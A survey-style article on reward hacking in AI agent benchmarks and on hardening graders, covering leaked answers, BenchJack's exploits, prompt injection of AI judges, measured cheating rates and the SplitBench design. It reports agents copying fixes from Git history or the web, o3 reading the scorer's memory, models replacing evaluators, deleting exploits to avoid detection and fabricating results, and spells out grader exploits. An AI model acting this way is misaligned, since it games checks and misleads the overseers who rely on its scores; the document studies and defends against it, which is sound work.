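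Answers can also survive outside the history. *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) describes training tasks in which the team removed a feature and its tests from a working project and asked the model to rebuild the feature. After the removal, the team rebuilt any files generated from the old code, scanned the images for remaining copies, and had other agents try to recover the answer.

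Sometimes the task description reveals the answer. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found 22 tasks whose instructions included details of the solution or the tests, for example by naming the block of code to change. They rewrote 18 and discarded the other four.

### An answer the scorer had already computed

Hidden data can also leak during grading. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast routine for a graphics processor. The scorer compared the routine's result with that of a routine known to be correct. Instead of doing the calculation, o3's code searched the running scorer for the correct result, which the scorer had already computed, and returned it. Wang, Li and colleagues list this kind of inspection among the reward hacks METR saw.

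This happened because the candidate's code could inspect the scorer while the scorer had the answer in memory. An operator can prevent this by running the candidate in a separate environment and computing or loading the expected answer only after the candidate has returned its own.

Some newer benchmarks are built on the assumption that candidates will look for the answers. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) describe attacking their own grading software during development. In one task, a test program read the files containing the expected outputs and passed 62 of 133 cases without solving the task. They now run candidates under an account that can't read those files.

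### Adding the tests after the agent stops

An agent can't find tests that aren't in its environment yet. SWE-bench and DeepSWE add their hidden tests at grading time, and the same approach works for written grading criteria. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI grader that judges each attempt against a list of criteria. The harness copies the list into the agent's container only after the agent has finished.

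A program that the agent left running could still read the list when it arrives, so the harness stops any such programs before grading. This is enough if the agent never returns to the container. But Zeng and colleagues' tasks have 5 to 15 steps, with grading after each one, and the agent continues from its own files. In the next step, it could use any tests left in its container, so Zeng and colleagues copy its files into a separate container and grade them there.

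### Why benchmarks are harder to keep secret

A contest's tests need to stay secret only until the contest ends, when organisers can publish them for practice. A benchmark has to stay useful for years because developers want to compare new models with old ones. During that time its tasks, and often its solutions, spread across the web and into training data, so a model can answer from memory, as happened with some of the CTF flags described earlier. Dan and colleagues point out that SWE-Bench Pro's public repositories and their fixes are older than the models under test, and blocking the network doesn't stop a model from recalling any fixes that were in its training data.

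An agent with web access can look up answers instead of remembering them, as CAISI found on Cybench. Jain used an AI auditor to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. In 57% of them, the agent found the fix on the public web, and in 9% it searched the Git history for the fix.

Agents can get answers from the benchmark's own website. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), an AI judge flagged 24 of a model's 500 passes on Terminal-Bench 2.1 as reward hacking. In one, the agent accidentally deleted the data it was supposed to recover, then downloaded the solution from the benchmark's public repository.

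Even a small clue can prompt an agent to search for the answer. One task in Jain's study was based on a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing tool. The container had a newer version of jq, so the agent could not reproduce the bug. It concluded that someone had already fixed the bug and went looking for the fix.

These leaks may have little effect on scores until a more resourceful model finds them. When Jain sealed the history and restricted web access, Opus 4.6's score on SWE-Bench Pro fell by less than one point, but Opus 4.8's fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

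A model that copies a fix may still be able to write one. Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, or about two thirds. The other cases are consistent with this. Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts, or about 55 percentage points of its score, but lost only 14 points in the stricter test. IQuest-Coder-V1 copied about 20 points' worth of answers and lost five. The last two comparisons are rough, since scores vary between runs and restricting the web can also hurt honest attempts.

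When a model has copied solutions, it is better to close the leak and run the tasks again than to score the copies. Counting them as successes overstates the model's ability, and counting them all as failures understates it.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it doesn't prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No web access | Looking up the fix during the run | Remembering it from training | Less realistic work |
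| Private test set | Looking up or training on the tests | Learning from repeated submissions | Outsiders can't check the tests |
| Inputs from a secret seed | Preparing or memorising outputs | Memorising a whole solution | Test versions may differ in difficulty |
| Newly written tasks | Most lookup and memorisation, at first | Leaks after publication | Expert time and smaller benchmarks |

Cutting off the web does little harm to reproducibility, because anyone can repeat the run under the same conditions. But it changes what the benchmark measures, since developers normally read documentation and download packages. Jain notes that some evaluations are meant to test how well an agent uses such resources. Zeng and colleagues block all network access except to the model's API in 56 of their 69 tasks. The other 13, which involve moving old projects to newer software, keep public network access.

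Developers have to trust whoever holds a private test set. Jimenez and colleagues announced a private test split for SWE-bench Multimodal in January 2025, and according to SWE-bench's website, developers can evaluate on that benchmark only through the maintainers' tool. Heiner and colleagues took 38 of their 60 tasks from private company code. They publish the scores and share the tasks on request, but they don't publish any real grading criteria.

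This secrecy makes errors harder to find. Dan and colleagues describe another team that repaired 102 SWE-Bench Pro tasks using public problem reports and outside audits. Outsiders could not have checked a private benchmark this way. After their own review, Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks, so errors in a private set could be just as common.

An operator can keep more of the test public by using a secret seed, a number from which a program generates test inputs. The same seed always produces the same inputs. The operator can publish the generator from the start and reveal the seed after grading. Nobody can prepare the outputs in advance, but others can later repeat the test exactly. Each new round of grading then needs a new seed.

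Contests have used changing inputs for years. In the regional round of Italy's olympiad, each student downloads a different input file for every attempt, runs a program on it and uploads the output (Audrito, Di Luigi and colleagues, 2021, *The Italian Job*). Zeng and colleagues generate new inputs at grading time for tasks that ask an agent to speed up a library. In an early version, a test program that stored its outputs appeared to make one cryptographic function 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The timing software now changes the inputs on every call.

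Generated inputs work only if the operator can reliably find the correct answers. For the speed tasks, the slow original library provides them. For many bug fixes, a person has to decide what the correct behaviour is. Versions of the same task can also vary in difficulty. For an earlier round of the Italian olympiad, Audrito and colleagues made only four versions of each question so that they could check them all by hand. One version was still easier because its numbers allowed a simpler strategy.

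New inputs also don't help if a model remembers the original program, because its code works on any input. For their PHP and Ruby tasks, Zeng and colleagues compare candidate programs with the original source code to detect copies with renamed parts, but they say they can't rule out memorisation.

Writing new tasks avoids the problem until their solutions spread, but it takes a lot of expert time. Small benchmarks also give less precise scores. For a model that passes half its attempts on 60 tasks, with three attempts at each, Heiner and colleagues put the 95% margin of error at between 7.3 and 12.7 points. Replacing old tasks also makes scores harder to compare over time.

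Whatever remedy they choose, operators can check whether agents look for answers. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds decoy solution and test files to Terminal-Bench 2.1 and records every attempt to read or change them. Each record is evidence that an agent opened a decoy, but the method misses agents that find answers elsewhere, so it gives only a lower bound on how often agents cheat.

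## When the code under test can write its own grade

Hiding the expected answers protects the score only if the agent also can't alter the code that checks its work or the report it produces. The International Olympiad in Informatics has faced this problem since 2010, when it began running contestants' code and the checking code as a single program.

### Linked graders at the olympiad

At the IOI, contestants write one or more functions instead of a program that reads and writes files. The organisers supply a small piece of checking code for the task, which they call a grader, and a linker combines it with the contestant's functions into one program.

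In *Olympiads in Informatics*, Mareš gives the example of a guessing game. The grader picks a secret whole number between 0 and 1,000,000, and the contestant's function has to find it by asking at most 20 times whether it is smaller than some other number. That is just enough questions for a binary search. For each question, the function calls the grader, which adds one to its count and answers. When the function returns its guess, the grader checks it and ends the program. The grader can report the result to the rest of the grading system through the exit code, a number that every program returns when it finishes.

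With this design, contestants don't have to write code that reads files efficiently, which is awkward in some languages. Calling a function is also much faster than exchanging messages with another program, so organisers can set tasks that involve a lot of interaction.

But a sandbox can't protect the grader from the contestant's function, because both run in the same program and the sandbox surrounds all of it. An operating system keeps separate programs out of each other's memory, but it doesn't separate two pieces of code in the same program. The contestant's function can therefore read everything the grader has in memory, including the secret number, and can change the grader's instructions.

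Organisers of past olympiads tried to make such attacks harder. They used obscure names, disguised the input, and had the grader write a secret marker at the start of its output. If the marker was missing, the output had not come from the grader. They also disguised the copy of the marker inside the grader.

Mareš describes a way around the marker. The grader must call standard library functions with well-known names, for example to write its output. If the contestant's code defines a function with the same name, the linker uses that one instead of the library's. The grader then passes its output, including the marker, to the contestant's code. Organisers can prevent this by linking the grader to the library before adding the contestant's code.

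They have no such remedy for an attack on the grader's memory. In the guessing game, a contestant's code can save a copy of that memory, ask some questions and then restore the copy, which also restores the earlier count of questions. Hiding the counter or storing it in several places doesn't help, because the attacker restores all of the memory at once and doesn't need to find the counter.

Mareš calls attempts to fix these problems futile, because nobody can maintain a proper security boundary between two compiled programs in the same process. He wants organisers to do the checking outside the sandbox. The interface is still in use, and IOI 2026 supplied sample graders with its tasks.

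Obscurity protects agent benchmarks even less, because many of them publish their grading code.

### The same mistake in SWE-bench

SWE-bench uses a test runner, a program that finds a project's tests, runs them and reports the results. The runner automatically loads certain configuration files from the project, which can contain code that changes the reported results. Before grading, the harness restores the test files that the original pull request changed but leaves other files that the agent's patch added. A patch can therefore include a configuration file that makes every test appear to pass. Wang and colleagues passed almost every task in SWE-bench Verified this way with nine lines of code, as described in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*

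The tests in this attack are correct and unchanged, but the harness accepts a log as proof even though the agent's code was running in the process that wrote it. Grading in a fresh container, as SWE-bench already does, doesn't solve this because the agent's patch has to go into the new container too.

The repair is only partial. When Houlamy and colleagues examined the harness for their November 2026 paper, it still used the test log to decide whether a patch passed. According to a note in the harness's code, a patch can print lines that look like passing tests. The harness catches these lines only if the test command also ends with an error.

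### Eight classes of flaw

The SWE-bench attack was the starting point for BenchJack, an automated tool that Wang and colleagues built to audit agent benchmarks. They first reviewed published cases of reward hacking and sorted the causes into eight classes.

| Class of flaw | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | SWE-bench Verified runs the agent's code and the tests in the same process | Run the checking code outside the agent's environment |
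| Answers shipped with the test | NetArena's public repository held all 5,000 questions and answers for one of its applications | Keep the answers out of the agent's files and off public sites |
| Running the agent's input as code | AgentBench's grader could execute an answer to a database question as a program | Treat answers as data and reject unexpected formats |
| Injection into an AI judge | WebArena pasted the agent's answer into the judge's instructions without marking it off | Mark off the agent's text and cross-check the verdict with fixed rules |
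| Weak text matching | Some WebArena tasks accepted any answer that contained the expected word, so a long list of guesses could pass | Require exact or near-exact matches for short answers |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | When MLE-bench's scoring code crashed, the missing score did not count as a failure | Count errors as failures |
| Trusting untrusted output | FrontierSWE read the score from a file that the agent could write | Compute the score from evidence outside the agent's control |
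| Excessive permissions | An AgentBench container had administrator rights and control of the host's container service, though the task needed neither | Grant only what the task requires |

These classes of flaw overlap. SWE-bench's flaw, for instance, is both an isolation failure and a case of trusting untrusted output. Flaws can also make each other worse. In AgentBench, an agent that got the grader to run its answer as code could forge its score, and unnecessary permissions would then have let it take over the host.

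Some of these flaws can give credit without any attack. While comparing their own grader with the originals, Houlamy and colleagues found five attempts at a DeepSWE task in which the tests crashed but the benchmark's grader still counted them as passed.

Wang and colleagues turned the eight classes into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers. One of the simplest checks is to run an agent that submits empty answers. If it scores above zero on any task, the scoring logic has a gap. For a more thorough review, designers ask what would happen if the agent controlled each value the scorer reads.

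### An audit of ten benchmarks

Going through the checklist by hand takes time, and every new version of a benchmark needs another review. BenchJack uses a coding agent (Claude Code in the published audit) to do this work. The agent maps how the benchmark runs and scores its tasks, searches the code for the eight classes of flaw, and writes an exploit meant to get the highest possible score without solving any tasks.

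The exploit must start the benchmark the official way and use an ordinary or minimal agent. It may use only information and actions available to a model during a real run. These rules exclude trivial tricks, such as changing the benchmark before it starts.

Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten benchmarks, with 8,614 tasks in all, covering software repair, machine learning, command-line work, web browsing, desktop computing and network management. BenchJack produced a working exploit for each benchmark and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a task. On AgentBench, whose tasks are more varied, the exploit passed all the database tasks but scored below 90% overall.

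BenchJack also reported 219 separate flaws. The exploits are firmer evidence than this count, because anyone can run an exploit and check the score, while individual findings are hard to verify. The count is also a poor measure of severity. Most of the flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark, and one flaw that affects the whole benchmark can do more damage than dozens that each affect a single task. Isolation failures were fairly rare, but they tended to expose every task. An isolation failure or misplaced trust in the agent's output was the main flaw in six of the ten benchmarks.

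In Terminal-Bench, one of the six, the agent can replace a download tool that the tests later use in the same container. The replacement then installs a test runner that always reports success. The replaced comparison tool in Forišek's survey exploits the same weakness.

Houlamy and colleagues found similar weaknesses when they converted tasks from Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE to SplitBench. AI agents wrote 429 attacks tailored to individual tasks, and the benchmarks' original graders accepted 230 of them (54%). One accepted attack simply deleted a vulnerable file that the task had asked the agent to fix.

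### Which benchmarks patches could repair

To see whether the flaws could be fixed, Wang and colleagues gave BenchJack's findings to a second coding agent, which patched each benchmark. The patches stopped nearly all the original exploits. BenchJack then attacked the patched versions, and on six of the ten benchmarks it found new exploits that worked on at least half as many tasks as the original ones had. These six included SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

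Wang and colleagues continued with the other four: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After up to three rounds of patching and renewed attacks, the share of tasks that BenchJack could pass by cheating fell from near 100% to under 10% on each, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

They attribute the difference to the original designs. If the agent and the evaluator share a process or an environment, a patch can block one route between them, but the next attack uses another, so the benchmark needs a redesign. Mareš reached a similar conclusion about linked graders, where repairing the library functions left the grader's memory exposed.

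SWE-bench Pro doesn't quite fit this explanation. The audit listed isolation failure as one of its main flaws, yet patches brought it below 10%. A shared environment makes repair much harder, but some benchmarks with one can still improve a great deal.

The zeros for WebArena and OSWorld show only that this auditor, using this coding agent, found no further exploit. A stronger model might find one, so operators have to repeat the audit as models improve.

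### What agents do without being told to cheat

BenchJack searched for exploits, but an agent trying to finish a task may never notice a flaw, or notice it and leave it alone. The audit therefore can't show how many published scores are wrong. To find that out, researchers have to give agents ordinary instructions and watch what they do.

In an early example from 2025, METR saw o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet hack their rewards in more than 30% of evaluation runs, according to Wang and colleagues. In one case, a model replaced the evaluator with a stand-in that accepted every submission. Wang and colleagues also cite an Anthropic report about a later model that deleted its exploit after using it, to avoid detection.

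**Impossible tasks.** ImpossibleBench (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, October 2025) gives agents programming tasks whose tests contradict the written specification. A program that follows the specification fails the tests, so every pass is a form of cheating. Agents passed by editing the tests or by redefining what it means for two values to be equal.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* reports that recent models GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 cheated on 78–100% of the impossible tasks in 2026 tests. But an agent can only cheat or fail on these tasks, and some agents may assume that the tests show what the user really wants. A high rate here doesn't mean that a model would cheat as often on a task it could solve.

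**Tasks with an honest solution.** *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses tasks that can be solved honestly, in an environment that also contains shortcuts, such as a file of precomputed answers or a checking script that the agent can read. The tasks involve processing data, investigating logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing records from several files. The instructions don't mention cheating or monitoring. Software records every command and file access, and a set of rules classifies the shortcuts.

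In one task, the agent had to train a model in five steps and report how well it worked. The checking script looked only for three numbers in the report and a model file. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script, invented plausible numbers and submitted an empty model file. The submission passed the visible check, and Thaman caught the deception only because a separate grader recalculated the results on hidden data.

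Thaman tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025, which fell into three groups:

- Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 took no shortcuts on the standard tasks.
- Four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, took them in fewer than 1% of cases.
- The other seven did so in about 4–14%. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest rates, and tampering with the evaluation was one of the main things both did.

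DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero are built on the same base model, but DeepSeek trained R1-Zero mainly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. Thaman regards R1-Zero's higher rate of reward hacking as strong evidence that the behavior is associated with this kind of training. The two models' later training also differs in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

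When Thaman made the tasks harder without adding shortcuts, all 13 models cheated more, and the two Claude models' cheating rates rose from zero to between 1% and 2%. A model's cheating rate on an easy benchmark may therefore be lower than its rate on difficult work.

Changing the environment had a larger effect. Thaman restricted file access, protected the files used in grading, checked intermediate steps and rejected malformed output. Across all models, the rate of shortcuts fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed.

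*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured tampering more directly. Agents had to improve a machine-learning model, and they could edit the script that calculated its score because it was in the same folder as the rest of the code. The instructions asked for a better score and didn't mention changing the script. In half of the runs, the agents tried to change how the score was calculated or reported. They never tried to read the held-out test data during training.

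That rate should be read with caution. Atinafu and Cohen used two small open models, TinyLlama and a version of Qwen 1.5, which are far weaker than current agents. They counted any change to the evaluation script as an attempt, whether or not the agent meant to cheat. They also ran two types of agent in equal numbers and reported only the combined rate, so one type could account for most of the tampering.

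In their comparison of defences, scripted attacks always succeeded when the agent could edit everything. Calculating the score with a clean copy of the scoring script stopped only the tampering, and blocking access to the test data stopped only the theft of that data, so both defences were needed to stop both attacks. With the clean copy, the ordinary agents' changes no longer affected any score, but a typical run took 25–31% longer.

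**Reading planted answers.** *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, the benchmark with decoy solutions and tests described earlier, provides the most recent rates. It measures how often agents read protected material, so it can't show how often they would alter a grader. It tested five models on 89 tasks with different instructions.

| Model | No warning | General warning against unintended solutions | Told not to open solution or test files | Told not to read the decoy folder |
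|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The figures from runs without a warning probably overstate cheating, because the decoy folder was among the agent's own files and a note inside described the contents without forbidding anyone to read them. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had found the reference solution in the test file, and offered to redo the task without it. An automatic grader would still record that run as an ordinary pass.

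The benchmark's developers consider the general warning the most realistic condition, because an operator can ask an agent not to cheat but can't list flaws that nobody has discovered. This warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models and failed with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Specific prohibitions worked much better, though not perfectly. In one run, GLM-5.2 had instructions not to read the contents of the folder, but it ran the solution and test scripts there, then noted that the instructions only forbade reading.

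The rate of cheating varies between benchmarks. The same four models that cheated on most of ImpossibleBench's tasks cheated on at most 2% of the tasks in EvilGenie, another test of reward hacking in programming. GLM-5.2 had the highest rate of the four with the decoy files and the lowest on ImpossibleBench. An operator therefore can't assume that an agent with a low rate on one benchmark will leave another benchmark's grader alone.

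### Judges that read what the agent writes

Some tasks have no fixed answer to compare with, so the operator asks an AI model to judge the result. The judge receives the grading criteria and the agent's work as one piece of text, and it may follow any sentence in the work that looks like an instruction. This is called prompt injection. Linked graders have flaws with a similar cause, because there too trusted instructions and untrusted material share the same space.

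WebArena uses an AI judge for two kinds of check. Wang and colleagues found that WebArena inserted the agent's final answer into the judge's prompt exactly as the agent wrote it. An agent could therefore include text in its answer that posed as part of the grading instructions and said the answer was correct. Since a single reply from the judge decides the task, one successful injection is enough to pass.

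Their checklist recommends putting clear markers around the agent's text, removing anything that resembles an instruction, and requiring the judge to reply in a fixed format. Giving the judge specific claims or actions to assess is also safer than giving it the agent's whole record. Where possible, fixed rules should confirm the verdict. These measures make injection harder, but they don't create a firm boundary because the judge still has to interpret text that the agent wrote.

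Wang and colleagues rate injection among the less severe classes of flaw, and it was not the main flaw in any of the ten benchmarks. Whether it works depends on the task and the judge model, so it is less reliable than copying a stored answer or forging a log.

The harm a fooled judge can do also depends on what else a pass requires. In ExploitGym, an agent that fools the judge without capturing the flag gets no credit. In some WebArena tasks, the judge's verdict is the only evidence, so an agent that fools the judge gets full credit.

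An AI that reviews transcripts for cheating has the same weakness, because the agent wrote much of the transcript. Houlamy and colleagues therefore recommend that a person consider the reviewer's findings before anyone changes a verdict.

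## Deciding the verdict outside the environment that runs the code

A program can't forge its verdict if a separate judge that it can't reach compares its answers with the expected ones. Mareš recommended this for contests after concluding that nobody can secure a grader that shares a process with the contestant's code.

### Mareš's remedy for contests

Some contest tasks only read an input and produce an output. For these, Mareš's survey in *Olympiads in Informatics* describes a design that keeps the convenient interface, in which contestants write functions, but moves the checking outside the sandbox. The organisers' code inside the sandbox reads the input, calls the contestant's function and writes down what it returns. After the program stops, a checker outside inspects the output. A contestant who takes over the organisers' code in the sandbox finds no answers there and can only write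 a different output.

Interactive tasks are harder because the checking code has to reply while the program runs. In the guessing game, Mareš would run that code as a separate process outside the sandbox. The contestant's function would send each question through a pipe, a channel between two processes, and wait for the reply. The secret number and the question count would then be in memory that the contestant's code can't read or change, so restoring an old copy of its own memory would no longer reset the count.

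Sending a message takes much longer than calling a function, so for tasks with a great many questions, Mareš suggests that the two processes share a block of memory. The checking process has to copy each message into its own memory before using it, because the contestant's code could otherwise change the message after the check. Mareš considers this design more complicated and says it needs further investigation.

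### Three degrees of separation

Agent harnesses separate the judge from the agent's code to different degrees:

- Some run the tests in the work environment, among the files and programs the agent left there.
- Some copy the candidate into a fresh test environment, but accept the result that this environment reports.
- A few keep the expected answers with a judge elsewhere and take only the code's outputs from the test environment.

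The table follows the comparison of harnesses by Houlamy and colleagues.

| Harness | Where the agent's code runs during grading | What decides the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| METR's Task Standard | Work environment | Scoring code in the same container, under a different user account |
| Harbor, shared container (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | Work environment | A test script in the same container |
| Inspect | Usually the work environment | A scorer on the host, using what it measures in the sandbox |
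| SWE-bench harness | Fresh container | The harness, using the test log from that container |
| Harbor, separate verifier (DeepSWE) | Fresh container | A test script in that container |
| Harbor with the Rewardkit Worker | The container that runs the tests, under a restricted account | Checking code in the same container |
| MirrorCode | Its own containers | A comparison of outputs outside those containers |
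| SplitBench | A fresh environment for each case | A judge on the host that holds the expected answers |

Moving the scoring code out of the agent's sandbox isn't enough to secure the verdict. Inspect's scorer runs on the host, where the agent can't edit it. But when a task requires running the agent's code, the scorer usually runs it in the sandbox where the agent worked, so modified tools or leftover processes there can still affect the results the scorer receives.

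In MirrorCode, agents have to rebuild a program from its behaviour. It is fairly easy to decide the verdict outside the environment that runs their code, since the judge only has to compare the new program's output with a reference. Most benchmarks have more varied tests that mix the inputs, the expected answers and the comparison in one file.

### Harbor's separate verifier

Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE both use Harbor's task format. According to Harbor's *Overview*, a task includes a test script that must write a numerical reward to a file inside the environment. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, that environment is the container the agent has just used.

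In May 2026, Harbor (2026) added the option of running the script in a separate sandbox. The task's author lists the files to copy into it, and everything else is left behind, including running processes. The new sandbox can have its own resource limits and its own testing software, which authors can install in advance so that a failed download doesn't spoil a run.

This stops an agent from leaving a modified download tool for the tests to use. But a separate verifier's image must contain the complete set of tests, according to documentation from Prime Intellect, whose software runs Harbor tasks. This matters less when the agent hands in a table of numbers, because nothing it wrote has to run beside the tests. In DeepSWE, though, the verifier applies the agent's patch and runs the changed program, so the agent's code ends up in the same sandbox as the tests.

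Harbor also offers Rewardkit, a package of ready-made checks for test scripts. According to Harbor's *Motivation & Design*, its developers found that popular benchmarks had complicated scripts and that code copied between tasks caused subtle errors. In October 2026, after an audit of Terminal-Bench's graders, Harbor's developers proposed an addition called the Rewardkit Worker. It runs submitted code under an unprivileged account, and file permissions prevent that account from accessing the expected answers. Terminal-Bench has begun to adopt the Worker.

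Houlamy and colleagues agree with the Worker's starting point, that submitted code should not report its own result, but they see remaining weaknesses. The answers are still in the container that runs the code, so a kernel flaw that gives an ordinary user administrator rights would expose them. OpenAI's automated pipeline has produced hundreds of exploits for such flaws in desktop Linux. Each task's author also has to choose to use the Worker and decide what to trust. If a check relies on the submitted program's exit code, the program can still report its own success. All of a task's test cases also share one container.

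### How SplitBench grades a task

SplitBench applies Mareš's principle to an agent's whole work environment. One of its tasks, taken from DeepSWE, concerns a small scripting language called ABS. The agent has to extend the interpreter, the program that runs ABS code, so that a slice of a text can skip characters. For example, `"abcdef"[::2]` must give `"ace"`. SplitBench grades the task in seven steps:

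1. The agent edits the interpreter in its work environment. It can try out expressions there, but these trials don't count towards the verdict.
2. SplitBench stops the work environment and compares its files with the original image. The candidate consists of the changed files in directories that the task declares in advance. Here that is the interpreter's source code, without its test files or previously compiled files.
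3. SplitBench copies the candidate onto a clean copy of the original image, builds the interpreter once and saves the result.
4. It starts a fresh test environment from the saved copy and sends in a challenge. The challenge lists expressions such as `"abcdef"[::2]`, but not their expected values.
5. A small program called the adapter runs each expression through the interpreter and reports the type and value of the result. The adapter has no way of knowing whether the result is correct.
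6. SplitBench checks the form of this report. It must be a single piece of structured data within a size limit, with only the declared fields, and each field has its own limits.
7. The judge, which Houlamy and colleagues call the Oracle, compares the reported value with `"ace"` in the hidden data. An error message or a different value fails the case.

SplitBench then destroys the test environment and starts another for the next case. The ABS task has four cases, which cover the 12 original tests and their 109 inputs.

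Houlamy and colleagues assume that the candidate can take over the whole test environment, including the adapter, and send any report it likes. Claiming that all tests passed doesn't help, because the judge checks only values. To pass, the candidate has to return the correct value for every expression in the challenge, which it first sees when it has to answer. The test environment has no network connection, so the candidate can't get outside help or pass the expressions on. For a well-tested task, the practical way to produce all the right values is to build the feature.

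The seven steps also treat the files the agent leaves behind as dangerous. A separate environment with no network access reads the files without running them. SplitBench then checks the list of files this environment returns instead of trusting it. Judge0 needed the same precaution when it handled files in a directory that untrusted code could change.

Using a new environment for each case also prevents code run in one case from tampering with the next. A Terminal-Bench task asks for one source file that works as both a Python program and a C program. The original tests run the Python version first and the compiled C version second, in the same container. The Python version can therefore replace the compiled program with one that prints the expected answer. SplitBench runs the two versions in different environments, so the replacement never reaches the second test.

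Some tasks can be graded without running the candidate. In one, the agent finds the winning moves from a picture of a chess position and writes them to a file. SplitBench reads the file up to a size limit, and the judge compares the moves with the correct ones.

The judge's code can be public, because the answers are in a separate data file. If the original tests use random inputs, the judge generates them from a secret seed. SplitBench stores the evidence, and the judge always gives the same verdict for the same evidence, so an operator can recompute any verdict later.

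### Moving existing benchmarks to SplitBench

To test whether this design works for existing benchmarks, Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert all 202 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1. One AI agent rewrote each task's grading, and a second agent looked for ways to break the new version. The two agents repeated this until the second one approved. They converted 180 tasks, 112 of DeepSWE's 113 and 68 of Terminal-Bench's 89.

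At public API prices, the median cost was about $10 per task, and all 180 tasks together cost about $3,000. These figures exclude the cost of the agents that coordinated the work and the cost of later repairs after the rules changed. The reviews were necessary because the reviewer found something to correct in 173 of the 180 conversions, and 67 of them had at least one security problem.

Fourteen of the 22 failures came from SplitBench's design. Seven of these were the tasks mentioned earlier, three whose result was a running process and four with a speed target. Another five needed special privileges or changes to system directories, and the last two had results outside any directory that SplitBench could capture. The other eight failures had practical causes. For example, two of the benchmarks' own reference solutions failed the original tests.

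Before accepting a conversion, Houlamy and colleagues ran four kinds of candidate through both the new grader and the original:

- The reference solution had to pass both.
- An unchanged project had to fail both.
- Plausible but wrong solutions had to get the same verdict from both.
- Attacks on the grading had to fail SplitBench.

The original graders accepted 230 of the 429 attacks described earlier, and SplitBench accepted none of them. SplitBench's result is weak evidence on its own, because a conversion had to reject every attack to qualify.

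Agreement on ordinary work is a better test of the conversions. Two agents, based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol, each attempted the tasks twice under the original graders and twice under SplitBench. Houlamy and colleagues then graded a copy of each attempt's files with the other grader. The verdicts agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons (98.7%) across 175 tasks.

None of the 18 disagreements came from an error in a conversion. Five were the DeepSWE attempts mentioned earlier, in which the original grader counted crashed tests as passed. In twelve others, the agent had changed the test files to suit its own code or added tests that did not compile. SplitBench always uses the original tests, while the benchmark's own grader ran whatever files the agent left. The last candidate passed or failed depending on the order in which its parallel parts ran.

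The 98.7% agreement excludes seven of the GPT agent's attempts, on two tasks, that SplitBench refused to grade because they contained symbolic links. The conversions of those tasks should have allowed such links. Counting all seven attempts as disagreements would lower the agreement to 98.2%.

The tasks also stayed about as difficult. The Sonnet agent passed 121 and 120 tasks in its two runs under the original graders, and 118 and 125 under SplitBench. The GPT agent passed 142 both times under the original graders, and 140 and 134 under SplitBench. SplitBench's tighter network limits may have prevented some passes, since they also turn off the model provider's web search.

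### Attacking the converted tasks

Houlamy and colleagues then told Claude Opus 5.5 to get a passing verdict on each of the 180 tasks without solving it. The model attempted each task twice, once with only a general description of SplitBench and once with the task's adapter and the judge's code as well. It never saw the hidden data.

| Outcome | Without the grading code | With the grading code |
|---|---|---|
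| Stopped by the model's safeguards | 41 | 12 |
| Rejected by SplitBench | 117 | 126 |
| Passed through weak tests in the original task | 14 | 33 |
| Passed with answers that were already public | 7 | 5 |
| Passed with a faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed through an error in the conversion | 1 | 1 |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |

Of the 307 attempts that finished, 64 passed. Access to the grading code raised the success rate from 16% to 25%, mainly because it helped the attacker find weak tests.

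The AI agents that reviewed the conversions had missed both errors. One conversion did not test the server that the task asked for. In the other, a comment in the judge's code revealed the answer to the chess position. Houlamy and colleagues conclude that a benchmark needs either an attack campaign like theirs or a person who checks every conversion.

The three faked implementations expose a weakness in the adapter, which has to load the candidate's code into its own process to run it. One task was to fix a library that wrongly accepted line breaks in header values. The candidate left the library unrepaired and replaced the adapter's function with one that detected the line breaks itself and reported a rejection. The judge could not detect the replacement because the reported results were correct.

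The campaign found no flaws in SplitBench, which is encouraging, but the attacker's instructions forbade it to escape the container, attack the network components or the host, send data to outside services, or gain extra privileges. Houlamy and colleagues added these limits because the model's safeguards otherwise stopped the attacks. They reviewed the code of the network components and the container configuration separately. The campaign therefore tested whether a candidate can trick the judge through its files and reports, but not whether an agent can break the software that keeps the environments apart. It also used one model and made only one attempt per task at each level of knowledge.

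The attack on the original graders was less complete. The safeguards stopped 264 of 360 attempts, and 71 of the remaining 96 passed without solving the task. When Houlamy and colleagues regraded those 71 candidates with SplitBench, it rejected 55. The other 16 passed both graders by exploiting weak tests or using public answers.

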